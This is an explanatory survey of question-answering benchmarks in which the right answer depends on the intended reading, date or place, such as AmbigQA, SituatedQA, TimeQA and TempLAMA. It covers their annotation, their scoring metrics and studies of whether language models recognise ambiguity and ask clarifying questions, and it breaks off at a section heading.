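# Questions whose answer depends on reading, date or place: AmbigQA, SituatedQA, TimeQA and TempLAMA compared

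## Why one question can have several correct answers

In question answering, a computer system receives a question in ordinary words and returns an answer. For factual questions the answer is usually short, such as a name, date or number, but many of these questions have several correct answers. Someone who asks when the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out may mean the London premiere, on 4 November 2001, or the release to cinemas, on 16 November. The player with the most three-point shots in the NBA, the North American basketball league, was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. If people ask which COVID-19 vaccine their government authorized first, the answer is AstraZeneca in South Korea and Pfizer in Australia.

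Four datasets published between 2020 and 2022 test how language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, handle such questions. The film question comes from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), for which people found every plausible answer to a question and rewrote the question to fit each one. The basketball and vaccine questions come from *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021), which collects answers to the same question for different dates and places. *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2021) introduced TimeQA, which pairs long Wikipedia articles with questions about a particular time. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) introduced TempLAMA, which consists of fill-in-the-blank sentences, one for each year in which a fact held.

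### Scoring against one answer

Earlier test sets mostly assumed that a question has one clear answer. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used test set built from real Google queries of eight words or more. An annotator first read the query alone and rejected it if it was ambiguous, incomprehensible or a request for an opinion. If the query passed, the same annotator read a Wikipedia page from the search results and marked the answer. One person annotated each training question, and five people annotated each question in the evaluation sets.

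Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, made a harder task from Natural Questions. They kept only the questions with answers of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) and removed the Wikipedia page, so a system starts from the question alone. This version, called NQ-Open, has 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing. A system's answer counts as correct if it matches any of the annotators' reference answers.

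Accepting any reference answer gives systems little leeway, because most questions have few of them. Min and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 distinct reference answers per development question and 1.8 per test question. If the annotator had marked only the cinema release date of the Harry Potter film, a system that gave the date of the premiere would get no credit. The rule about rejecting ambiguous queries did little to prevent this, probably because annotators applied it before they opened the page. The film question looks unambiguous until one reads the article and finds two dates.

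Min and colleagues compared the five annotations of each NQ-Open test question pair by pair and found agreement only 49.2% of the time. They attributed the disagreement largely to ambiguous questions, but they counted two answers as agreeing only if their strings matched. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 people answer "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle". Six of them marked "to the lungs", four "the lungs" and four "lungs". These fourteen people gave the same answer in different words, so only 27 of their 91 pairs (about 30%) match exactly. An unknown share of the disagreement in NQ-Open is therefore about wording.

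In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) checked by hand 150 answers from Google's language model T5 that automatic scoring on Natural Questions had marked wrong. In 20 cases the answer differed from the reference only in phrasing. In another 20 it was correct but missing from the list of reference answers, and in 17 the question could not be settled without knowing the date or the article behind it. In one of these, about who is secretary of state for Northern Ireland, the reference answer was Karen Bradley and T5 gave her immediate predecessor, James Brokenshire. The remaining 93 answers, or 62%, were plain errors.

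A larger check followed the 2020 EfficientQA competition, which used new questions of the NQ-Open kind. In *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) had three people rate each of the systems' answers. The raters had to consider whether the right answer might depend on when or where someone asked the question, on an unstated intent, or on opinion. Microsoft's entry scored 54.0% by automatic matching, 65.8% when answers rated "definitely correct" counted, and 78.1% when "possibly correct" answers counted too. Missing context accounts for much of the last increase. In a sample of 50 questions with "possibly correct" answers, 20% had an unclear reference to a person or event, 20% did not make clear what kind of answer the asker wanted, and 18% depended on the date.

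One fixed list of answers may still be good enough for ranking systems. When the organisers kept only the questions that no rater had found ambiguous, about half of the set, only the second and third of the eight systems changed places. A fixed list is much less useful for finding out how a system handles a question with several answers, and even careful people may not agree on what belongs in the list for such a question. All three raters called "who has the most superbowl rings" ambiguous, but each took a different view on whether a team, the Pittsburgh Steelers, was an acceptable answer or the asker must have meant a person.

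Fixed answers also become outdated, but researchers still use them. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) identified the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions and searched for the current answers in July 2025. By then, 24.19% of the reference answers were out of date. The eight models tested gave a current answer that was marked wrong on between 9.5% and 24% of the time-sensitive questions. The highest figure, for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, may be too high because the same model had extracted current answers from the search results.

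### Question, context and answer

In Zhang and Choi's notation, *q* is a question, *c* is its context, and *a* is the answer that *q* and *c* together determine. The question's wording may leave *c* out. Zhang and Choi use *c* for dates and places, but it can also stand for the reading that the asker intends. If *q* is the question about three-point shots, then *a* is Reggie Miller when *c* is 2005 and Ray Allen when *c* is 2014.

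A question is context-dependent if there are two contexts, *c*₁ and *c*₂, in which its answers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, differ. "Who composed the music for the first Harry Potter film?" is a static question because its answer has been the same since the film came out. Zhang and Choi count only contexts in which the question makes sense, which excludes asking who ran Google at a date before the company existed. The wording of a question about the capital of Kazakhstan doesn't show whether the answer depends on the date; one has to know that the capital moved in 1997.

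Sometimes the asker states the context in the question. In "Which team did LeBron James play for in 2007?", the time specifier "in 2007" makes the answer the Cleveland Cavaliers. Chen and colleagues found time specifiers in fewer than 5% of Natural Questions, so people don't usually search this way. Context can also come separately from the question's wording, as when a phone sends the user's location with a query. In their experiments, Zhang and Choi put such context into the question itself by adding a phrase like "as of 2017" to the end.

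Questions often leave out the context needed to choose between answers. "When was the last time states were created?" has the answer 1 October 1996 in Nigeria and 1959 in the United States, and the question doesn't name a country. Researchers differ on whether to call a question ambiguous when it lacks only a date. A system must list the answers, ask what the user meant, or use a default, which is the date, place or reading it assumes when the question gives none.

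A default answer is hard to detect from one question. A model that answers "Ray Allen" whatever the date is right when *c* = 2014, and so is a model that uses the date. Only a test with *c* = 2005, where "Ray Allen" is wrong, distinguishes them. Showing that a model tracks context therefore requires testing the same *q* under at least two contexts with different answers. A model can score 50% on such a pair while ignoring the context.

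### Closed-book and open-book answering

Roberts and colleagues compare the two ways of testing a system to closed-book and open-book exams. In the closed-book test, the model receives only the question and has to rely on what it learned in training. In the open-book test, it also has documents, either supplied with the question or found by a search.

Access to documents helped considerably when these datasets were new. On NQ-Open, Zhang and Choi report 41.5% for DPR, a system that searches Wikipedia and reads the passages it finds, and 24.1% for the closed-book model BART-large. The best closed-book T5 model reached 35.2%. More recently, *NanoKnow* (2026) compared small language models called nanochat with and without documents. Every model's accuracy rose sharply when it received a passage containing the answer, though the relative gain was smaller for larger models.

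The date causes errors in both closed-book and open-book settings. A closed-book model has no information about events after its training data ends. An open-book system can use newer documents, but it can also use outdated ones. Jiang and colleagues found this with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that each come with a Wikipedia passage. They took the share of a model's answers that agreed with current facts and subtracted the share that agreed with BoolQ's own, partly outdated answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was 2.67 points without the passage and −12.22 with it, so the old passages shifted the model's answers towards the outdated ones.

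### Exact match, precision, recall and F1

All this work uses two measures that Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) defined for *SQuAD*, a reading test. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer after minor normalisation, which typically ignores capitalisation, punctuation and articles. Suppose a system answers four questions. It answers "The Cleveland Cavaliers" where the reference is "Cleveland Cavaliers", and "Ray Allen" where the reference is "Ray Allen", and both match. Its third answer, "16 November 2001", fails against "November 16, 2001" because the word order differs. Its fourth, "Reggie Miller", is wrong because the reference is "Ray Allen". EM is 2/4, or 50%.

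F1 gives partial credit and combines two quantities. Precision is the share of what the system produced that is correct. Recall is the share of the correct material that the system produced. F1 is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which lies closer to the lower of the two. In SQuAD the units are words. The score for a question is the best F1 against any of its reference answers, and the final figure is the average over all questions. Min and colleagues, who expect several answers to one question, count whole answers instead. The difference matters more than the shared name suggests:

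| Unit | System's answer | Reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team | Cleveland Cavaliers | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.67 |
| Words | 4 November 2001 | 16 November 2001 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Whole answers | 16 November 2001 | 4 November 2001 and 16 November 2001 | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |

The basketball answer is correct but wordy. The answer "4 November 2001" belongs to a different reading of the film question, but it gets two thirds of the credit because the month and year match. In the last row, the system found only one of two correct answers. An F1 of 0.67 can result from any of these cases, so F1 scores from different datasets cannot be compared without checking the units.

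Exact match gives no credit for a half-right date, but it also marks harmless rewording as wrong. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's, they got 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1. Most of the mismatches came from phrases that one person included and another left out. A perfect score is therefore not a realistic ceiling for either measure.

### Facts with dates in Wikidata

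To score an answer for a given date, someone has to know what was true on that date. TimeQA and TempLAMA both take this from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A basic Wikidata fact has a subject, a relation and an object, and it can carry qualifiers that limit when it holds. One example in *Temporal Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2024), a survey of the field, is:

Barack Obama – position held – President of the US; start date 20 January 2009; end date 20 January 2017.

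Each kind of qualifier has a code: P580 for a start, P582 for an end and P585 for a single point in time. Chen and colleagues collected the facts that have these codes and joined those with the same subject and relation into a timeline. For LeBron James and the relation "plays for", part of it runs:

2003 → 2010: Cleveland Cavaliers; 2010 → 2014: Miami Heat.

In a timeline like this, the subject and relation form the question *q*, any date on the line can serve as the context *c*, and the answer *a* is the object whose interval contains that date. A program can generate thousands of such triples without anyone having to guess what an asker meant.

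A question that specifies a year can still have two correct answers if the answer changed during that year. LeBron James, for example, played for both Cleveland and Miami in 2010. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) avoided this problem in an experiment on TempLAMA by keeping only the years with a single correct object.

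## AmbigQA: find every answer and say which reading gives it

In AmbigQA, a system receives a question and must find every plausible answer and write a disambiguated question for each one. The missing context is sometimes a date, but more often the event, person or kind of answer the asker has in mind. No database lists what people might mean by an ordinary question the way Wikidata lists which team LeBron James played for in a given year, so Min and colleagues paid workers to find the possible meanings by searching Wikipedia.

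### The task and the data

The input is a question *q*, and the output is a list of pairs, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ). Each *y* is an answer to *q*, and all should be equally plausible. Each *x* is *q* with the smallest change that makes *y* the only correct answer. For the question about the Harry Potter film, adding "at the Odeon Leicester Square" gives 4 November 2001, and adding "in cinemas" gives 16 November 2001. The input does not specify *n*. If a question has only one answer, the correct output is that answer with the question unchanged.

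Strictly speaking, AmbigQA is the task and AmbigNQ is the data, though later authors often use "AmbigQA" for both. AmbigNQ has 14,042 questions, all from NQ-Open. About half of them have more than one answer:

| Part | Questions | One answer | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,036 | 53% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| Development | 2,002 | 49% | 23% | 14% | 13% |
| Test | 2,004 | 44% | 24% | 16% | 16% |

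The test questions are harder than the development questions because of how NQ-Open selects them. A question enters NQ-Open if at least one annotator found a short answer to it. One annotator looked at each development question, and five looked at each test question. If each annotator has a 50% chance of finding a short answer to a question, that question has a 50% chance of entering the development set and a 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97% chance of entering the test set. Difficult questions are therefore more common in the test set, and every system Min and colleagues tried scored lower there.

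### How workers found the answers

Annotators for Natural Questions marked answers on a single page chosen for them, while the AmbigNQ workers had only the question and a search box limited to English Wikipedia. For most questions, the AmbigNQ workers wrote several search queries and opened several pages. They did the work in February and March 2020 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

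For each development and test question, two workers, called generators, independently wrote lists of answers and disambiguated questions. In 37% of cases, their answers matched exactly and no validator was needed. Otherwise, a validator compared the two lists, with access to the pages the generators had read, and could accept them, reject them or combine their correct parts. The validator accepted both lists in 39% of all cases. In the remaining 24%, one generator had missed an answer that the other found or had included an invalid one. Each training question had one generator and no validator, which probably explains why fewer training questions have several answers.

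When Min and colleagues scored the generators' answers against each other, they got an F1 of 60.8 out of 100. Two of the authors also annotated 50 of the validated questions, and their answers agreed with the workers' at 89.0. People who search separately find rather different answers, but they mostly agree on which answers are valid once someone has found them. The 89.0 is based on only 50 questions and provides little evidence about answers that everyone missed.

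The answers to some questions, such as "When does the new family guy season come out?", depend on when someone asks. Answers for every possible date would make an endless list, so workers rewrote such questions for up to three of the latest events before 1 January 2018. For this question, the reference answers are the start dates of seasons 16, 15 and 14, in 2017, 2016 and 2015. A system that correctly gives the date of this year's season gets no credit, so AmbigNQ cannot measure whether a model takes today's date into account.

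### Six types of ambiguity

Min and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100 development items by type of ambiguity. The shares add up to more than 100% because an item can belong to several types.

| What is unclear | Share | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | In what season do Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy*? | Season 5 (informally), season 7 (legally) |
| Which properties count | 27% | How many episodes does season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins* have? | 25 without the video-only episode, 26 with it |
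| Which person or thing | 23% | How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career? | 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.), 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
| What kind of answer | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name"? | Hillsong Live (the group), Brooke Ligertwood (the lead singer) |
| Which time | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | 2017 (season 16), 2016 (season 15), 2015 (season 14) |
| Which part of the question | 3% | Who was British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement? | Winston Churchill (prime minister), Victor Hope (viceroy) |

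The shares are rough because they come from a sample of 100. Sampling error alone means the true share for time could be between about 8% and 21%, and other researchers dispute the reported share on different grounds.

In most of these examples, the wording doesn't reveal the ambiguity. Someone who has heard of only one American football player called Clay Matthews will see nothing unclear in the question about his sacks (tackles of the opposing quarterback). A reader finds the two totals only after learning that a father and son share the name. Likewise, a reader has to look up *Seven Deadly Sins* to learn that there is an extra episode to include or leave out. The question about the prime minister and the viceroy is an exception, since its wording asks for two people.

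Workers' changes to the questions vary just as much. They often added a year or another number, or replaced "who" with a more exact phrase like "which group". But the 100 most common word changes account for only 36% of the total, and the 1,000 most common for 69%, so a system could not do the task with a short list of standard changes.

### Scoring the answers and the disambiguated questions

To score a system, Min and colleagues compare the *m* pairs it produced with the *n* reference pairs. Reference pair *j* consists of a disambiguated question *r*ⱼ and a set *Y*ⱼ of acceptable ways to write its answer, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan". Each pair from the system gets a score between 0 and 1:

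*s*ᵢ = maxⱼ 1[*y*ᵢ ∈ *Y*ⱼ] × *f*(*x*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

The bracketed term is 1 if the system's answer is in the set *Y*ⱼ and 0 if it isn't. The function *f* measures how similar the system's disambiguated question is to the reference one. A wrong answer scores zero whatever question comes with it. Precision and recall are then

precision = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₘ) / *m*

recall = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₘ) / *n*

and F1 combines them in the usual way. If *f* is always 1, the result depends on the answers alone.

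A system that gives only one of the two Harry Potter dates (*m* = 1, *n* = 2, *s*₁ = 1) again gets an F1 of 0.67. If it adds the other date, F1 rises to 1. If it adds a wrong date, precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 falls to 0.5. So for a question with two reference answers, a second guess raises the expected score if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

A system that gives only one answer, and a correct one, to a question with *n* reference answers gets an F1 of 2/(*n* + 1), which is 0.67 for two reference answers, 0.5 for three and 0.4 for four. Given the mix of questions in the test set, a system that did this for every question could score about 74 out of 100 overall and about 54 on the questions with several answers. A model that always uses a default reading can therefore get a fairly high F1.

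Two further scores also grade the disambiguated questions. One uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the word sequences two texts share. It works badly here because a disambiguated question is supposed to differ from the original as little as possible. On development questions with several answers, a system that copied the original question scored 15.9, while the trained model that wrote new questions scored 14.3. When both received the reference answers, so that only the questions could be wrong, copying scored 47.4 and the trained model 40.1.

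Min and colleagues therefore introduced EDIT-F1, which compares only the changes to the original question. It calculates F1 between the words the system added and deleted and those the reference added and deleted. In their example, the reference changes "Who made the play the crucible?" by replacing "made" with "wrote". A system that instead adds "in 2012" scores zero, although its question looks much like the reference. Copying the original question also scores zero. The trained model scored 8.0, or 19.2 when it was given the reference answers.

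EDIT-F1 has the opposite weakness, since it penalises a correct change that is worded differently from the reference. If the reference for the Harry Potter question adds "in cinemas" and a system adds "in theaters", EDIT-F1 is 0.5 because only "in" matches. If the system gave only this disambiguated question and its correct date, its precision would be 0.5, its recall 0.25 and its overall F1 0.33. Low scores for the disambiguated questions therefore reflect some harmless differences in wording as well as real failures.

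### The 2020 baselines

Min and colleagues tested several systems built from models of the time. The simplest, Disambig-First, tried to resolve the ambiguity before searching Wikipedia. A classifier labeled each question as ambiguous or not from its text alone. For those labeled ambiguous, BART generated disambiguated questions, and DPR searched Wikipedia to answer each one.

The other systems searched first. One took every answer to which DPR gave a likelihood above a set threshold. Another, SpanSeqGen, retrieved 100 passages, ranked them, and gave the best ones to a BART model that generated a list of answers. Both systems then used a separate BART model to write the disambiguated questions from the original question, the answers and the passages.

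The best version of SpanSeqGen was also trained on NQ-Open questions with only one known answer. The researchers gave each question and its known answer to several trained models, which generated further answers. If a majority of the models produced the same further answer, the researchers added it to the training data. If no model produced one, they kept the question as a single-answer example. They then trained new models on the enlarged data.

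These are the F1 scores on the test set, out of 100:

| System | Answers, all questions | Answers, questions with several | With EDIT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disambig-First | 24.8 | 18.8 | 2.2 |
| DPR with a threshold | 32.3 | 24.8 | 5.5 |
| SpanSeqGen | 33.5 | 24.5 | 5.8 |
| Several SpanSeqGen models voting | 35.2 | 24.5 | 5.7 |
| The same with added NQ-Open data | 35.9 | 26.0 | 6.3 |

Disambig-First did worst. Its classifier correctly judged whether a question was ambiguous 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common class. Its disambiguated questions often sounded sensible but did not fit the facts. For a question about where the 2012 film *Snow White and the Huntsman* was filmed, it generated questions about filming in 2017 and about the first season of the TV series. Min and colleagues concluded that a system has to read the evidence to recognise and describe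 an ambiguity. That may be less true of a model with more world knowledge than the ones they used.

Training on lists of answers helped only slightly. DPR trained on NQ-Open alone, with a threshold chosen on AmbigNQ development data, scored 23.2 on test questions with several answers. After training on AmbigNQ as well, it scored 24.8.

### One answer where several are correct

The best system's main problem was giving too few answers. On development questions with several answers, its precision was 49.6 but its recall was only 25.3. SpanSeqGen's answer lists were also less than half as long as the reference lists, averaging 3.0 tokens against 6.7.

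Min and colleagues then examined 50 of the best system's outputs by hand. Of the 28 questions with several correct answers, the system found all the answers to one (the British prime ministers during the First World War), some of the answers to 20, and none to seven. For 15 of those 20, it gave only one answer. When asked who played Kelly on *The Drew Carey Show*, for example, it named only Brett Butler, one of four actresses who played different characters called Kelly or Kellie.

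A single answer could be a sensible default if most people would mean that reading. Min and colleagues thought this was arguably so in four of the 15 cases, such as naming a song's famous performer when the question could also mean its little-known writer. They saw no good reason to prefer the system's answer in the other 11. The sample is small, but it suggests that these models often answered only one reading without good reason.

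The same system correctly answered 13 of 20 questions that had a single answer (65%), well above the best systems' score of about 42% on NQ-Open. Min and colleagues took this as a sign that unmarked ambiguity makes NQ-Open scores too low. But 20 questions are too few to establish this, and questions with only one answer may be easier.

*A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) later used F1 over whole answers to train models to give more answers. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns from a numerical reward. The reward was based on F1, so two correct answers scored higher than one. The training questions came with only one answer each, so the researchers first used several search models to propose others and other models to check the evidence. They found alternatives for 19.0% of 49,938 questions.

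Long lists remain difficult even for much stronger models. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses generated questions that combine an ambiguous name with several steps of reasoning. One asks for the films directed by cast members of *City of God*, a title shared by two films. GPT-5 with a search tool found exactly the right set of answers to 13% of the ambiguous questions. The models tested typically had precision above 70% but much lower recall, so they left answers out. Ambiguity only partly explains the low scores, since GPT-5 got just 21% of the unambiguous questions completely right. These questions had 8.8 correct answers on average.

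### Incomplete and disputed answer lists

All these scores depend on the reference lists, which may be incomplete. A worker who stops searching after two answers may miss another on a page they didn't read. If a system finds a correct answer that the workers missed, its precision goes down.

*ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022), a later project, gives an idea of how much one person misses. People wrote a paragraph answering each of 6,316 ambiguous questions from AmbigNQ. Most writers received the reference answers, but for 200 questions, writers received only the question and had to find the readings themselves. Their paragraphs contained 51.8% of the reference answers on average, compared with 98.4% for writers who had the list. Differences in wording don't explain the gap, because human judges found similar figures, 52.7% and 94.3%, when they read the answers to 45 questions. Some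 writers may have left out answers that seemed unimportant, and they had no special training for this version of the task. Even so, one person's search is a poor guide to the full list, and AmbigNQ's training data relies on one person per question.

AmbigNQ nevertheless seems more accurate than NQ-Open. In 29.4% of development examples, the NQ-Open answer is missing from the AmbigNQ list. Min and colleagues checked 50 of these examples and judged the AmbigNQ answers correct in 92%. Many of the mismatches were only differences in wording, but in 22% NQ-Open was wrong. For instance, NQ-Open gives John Fitch as the first person in the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but he entered it in 2006, after Thomas Edison in 1973.

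In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) found other problems with AmbigNQ. They selected 96 of its ambiguous questions, wrote four more, and corrected the readings and answers by hand. A question about who made the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart" had six disambiguated questions but only two different answers. Another asked when *The Haves and the Have Nots* started, and its answers included the dates of episodes 105 to 107. They also rejected some questions as unambiguous. In their view, a question about the "latest" version of the iPhone's software has one answer, and workers who listed the versions from 2017, 2016 and 2014 had changed the question.

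The corrections seem to affect scores. Tang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to list all plausible answers, and it scored an F1 of 68.5 on the corrected set and 46.9 on 1,000 original questions. They counted only the reference answers that the model could give when asked the disambiguated question, so these figures aren't comparable with those from 2020. The two sets also contain different questions, which may account for part of the gap.

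Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, checked a larger sample of 2,000 questions. They dropped 321 because the answers change over time. Among the remaining 1,679, they added missing answers to 56 and corrected wrong or outdated answers in 73. They also relabelled 206 ambiguous questions as unambiguous and 15 unambiguous ones as ambiguous. By these counts, about a third of the questions originally labelled ambiguous lost the label.

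Most of that relabelling comes from a stricter definition. Lee, Park and colleagues call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one reading. Workers had given a mountain peak, a state and a country as the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, but these all describe the same place. The band and the singer of a song also count as one reading, so the question about "What a Beautiful Name" would probably not be ambiguous under this definition. Listing both the band and the singer may well help someone who asks who sings a song, but it's a poor test of whether a model has noticed that the question could mean different things. The finding that over half of NQ-Open questions are ambiguous therefore depends heavily on the definition.

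Answers also go out of date. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CondAmbigQA*, complain that datasets like AmbigQA don't publish the version of Wikipedia that the annotators used. Min and colleagues name the version that their models read, from 20 January 2020, but AmbigQA's annotators searched Wikipedia over the following two months. Li and colleagues also consider it infeasible to list every possible reading. For each of their own 200 questions, they retrieved 20 Wikipedia passages and had annotators, with help from GPT-4o, record only the answers that these passages support. This lets others check a list of answers against fixed evidence, but it excludes any reading that the search missed.

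### Long answers and clarifying questions

A list of answers doesn't tell the user why there are several. Stelmakh and colleagues give the example of who ruled France in 1830, which has two correct answers because a revolution that year replaced the ruler. In ASQA, a system therefore has to write a paragraph that includes the different answers and explains how they are related.

AmbigNQ's disambiguated questions make it possible to score such a paragraph automatically. A separate reading model receives the paragraph and tries to answer each disambiguated question from it. Its answers, compared word by word with the reference answers, give a score called Disambig-F1. Stelmakh and colleagues combine this with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording a paragraph shares with those that people wrote:

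DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

Because the two scores are multiplied, a system can't do well with a bare list of names or with fluent text that lacks the answers. T5 scored 15.7 without retrieved passages and 33.7 with five. People who started from the question alone scored 42.3, and people who had the reference answers scored 61.8. T5 sometimes mixed up the readings even when it had the right passages. One paragraph it generated has Rick Baker winning the 2017 mayoral election in St. Petersburg, Florida, in one sentence and losing it in the next.

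*Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2023) used the disambiguated questions to train a model that writes specific questions from Wikipedia passages. The model produced 127 million questions, of which only 5.8 million had more than one answer. A system that searched both this collection and Wikipedia scored 1.9 DR points higher than the earlier ASQA baselines.

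Another option is to ask the user. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAmbigNQ, which has a clarifying question for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions from AmbigNQ. If someone asks what *Catch Me If You Can* is based on, the clarifying question is "Which version: the 2002 film, the book, or the musical?" OpenAI's InstructGPT drafted the clarifying questions, and human editors changed 71.8% of them.

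Lee, Kim and colleagues also asked people whether they preferred a clarifying question or a list of all the answers for 100 ambiguous questions, with three people judging each. The majority preferred the clarifying question in 59% of cases and the list in 33%, with no majority in the rest. Those who chose the clarifying question found it shorter and easier to use, especially when there were many readings. However, the judges were comparing responses to someone else's question, so the result may not hold for people who want an answer quickly.

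The CAmbigNQ baselines had F1 scores of 61.3 for detecting ambiguous questions, 25.1 for the options in the clarifying question and 40.5 for the final answers. The detector was given relevant passages as well as the question, but its accuracy was 63.9%, no better than the 67% of the 2020 classifier that used the question alone, although the test questions were different. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) uses AmbigNQ to study whether newer models recognise ambiguity and ask about it.

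The models in CAmbigNQ also had trouble using a reading once they had it. Lee, Kim and colleagues added each option from a clarifying question to the original question and had a model answer the revised question. The clarifying questions had 3.7 options on average but led to only 2.5 different answers, because the model often gave the same answer for different options.

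## Whether models recognise an ambiguous question and ask about it

The CAmbigNQ models asked clarifying questions because researchers had trained them to. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie tested whether general-purpose models ask without such training. They used 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous, and 2,460 disambiguated versions of the ambiguous ones. The ten models tested were six from OpenAI (from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1), two Claude models from Anthropic, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. All are older than the leading models of late 2026. The paper mostly calls the Claude models version 3.5, but one table lists version 4.5.

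### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

Su and Cardie asked each model to answer the questions and compared the answers with the references. In a separate prompt, they asked it to judge whether each question was ambiguous. They also had another model, GPT-5-nano, read the replies from the answering test and note whether each one answered, refused or asked for clarification. These are the results when the models had no Wikipedia passages to read:

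| Model | Ambiguous questions labelled correctly | Unambiguous questions labelled correctly | Average of the two | Clarification requests on ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 61.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 59.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 54.6% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 39.5% | 52.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 50.8% | 55.6% | 0.5% |
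| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 58.6% | 59.9% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 62.2% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 53.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 31.8% | 50.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 36.7% | 52.4% | 0.3% |

Eight of the ten models labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions correctly, but they also called many unambiguous questions ambiguous. GPT-4o did this with 61.9% of the unambiguous questions and 65.4% of the disambiguated ones. GPT-4, by contrast, recognised only 15% of the ambiguous questions, or 27% when given passages.

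Averaging the two accuracies corrects for such biases, since a model that gave every question the same label would score 50%. These models scored between 50.8% and 62.2%, so they distinguished ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones only slightly better than chance, and the word "knowing" in the paper's title is too strong. AmbigQA's disputed labels may partly explain the low scores.

When the models did recognise an ambiguous question, they attributed the ambiguity to shared names or different versions of a work more often than people did. People more often pointed to scope, such as whether the answer to where the First World War was fought should be a continent, a front or a single battle.

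In the answering test, the models rarely asked what the user meant. Most answered more than 95% of the questions, and none refused more than 2% of the ambiguous ones. Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often, on 4.9% of ambiguous questions, but it also did so on 5.4% of unambiguous ones, so its requests showed little relation to whether the question was ambiguous. Claude Sonnet was more selective, asking on 2.3% of ambiguous questions and 0.2% of unambiguous ones, although 2.3% is only about 13 questions.

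These figures may undercount the replies that revealed ambiguity. GPT-5-nano had no category for replies that list several answers or state an assumption, so a reply with both Harry Potter dates would count as an ordinary answer. Su and Cardie also asked the models to answer directly, which may have made clarifying questions less likely.

GPT-5-nano's labels are not fully consistent either. It labelled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as giving an answer, none as refusing and 0.3% as asking for clarification. At least 99.2% should therefore be labelled as only giving an answer, but it gave just 91.7% that label. Clarifying questions would still be rare even if their true rate were several points higher.

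Instructions to refuse ambiguous questions seem to have had little effect. In a run with the "refuse if ambiguous" setting, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 52.0% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 53.2% without it, so the model can't have refused many of the questions it was able to answer.

### How retrieved passages affect the replies

Su and Cardie repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The average rate of clarifying questions on ambiguous questions fell from 1.2% to 0.4%. A passage that clearly supports one answer gives a model a reply, but it may not mention the other readings.

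Passages also made most models more likely to call a question unambiguous. Eight of the ten labelled more of the unambiguous questions correctly, but six labelled fewer of the ambiguous ones correctly. Su and Cardie conclude that the models treat passages as a sign that a question has an answer and don't check whether the passages support several readings. That may be too harsh, since the models got slightly better at recognising ambiguity overall, with the average of the two accuracies rising from about 56% to 60% across the ten. However, they asked about ambiguity even less when given passages.

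A model probably recognises a second reading more easily when the passages it is given contain one. Lee, Park and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B a plain instruction to answer and counted a question as flagged if the reply contained a word or phrase such as "ambiguous" or "not clear". The F1 for flagging ambiguous questions was 3.7 without passages, 27.5 with passages found by search, and 53.8 with passages that annotators had chosen to support the different readings. Llama 2 hardly improved, though, and a phrase like "not sure" can also mean that a passage lacks the answer.

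### Why models might not ask

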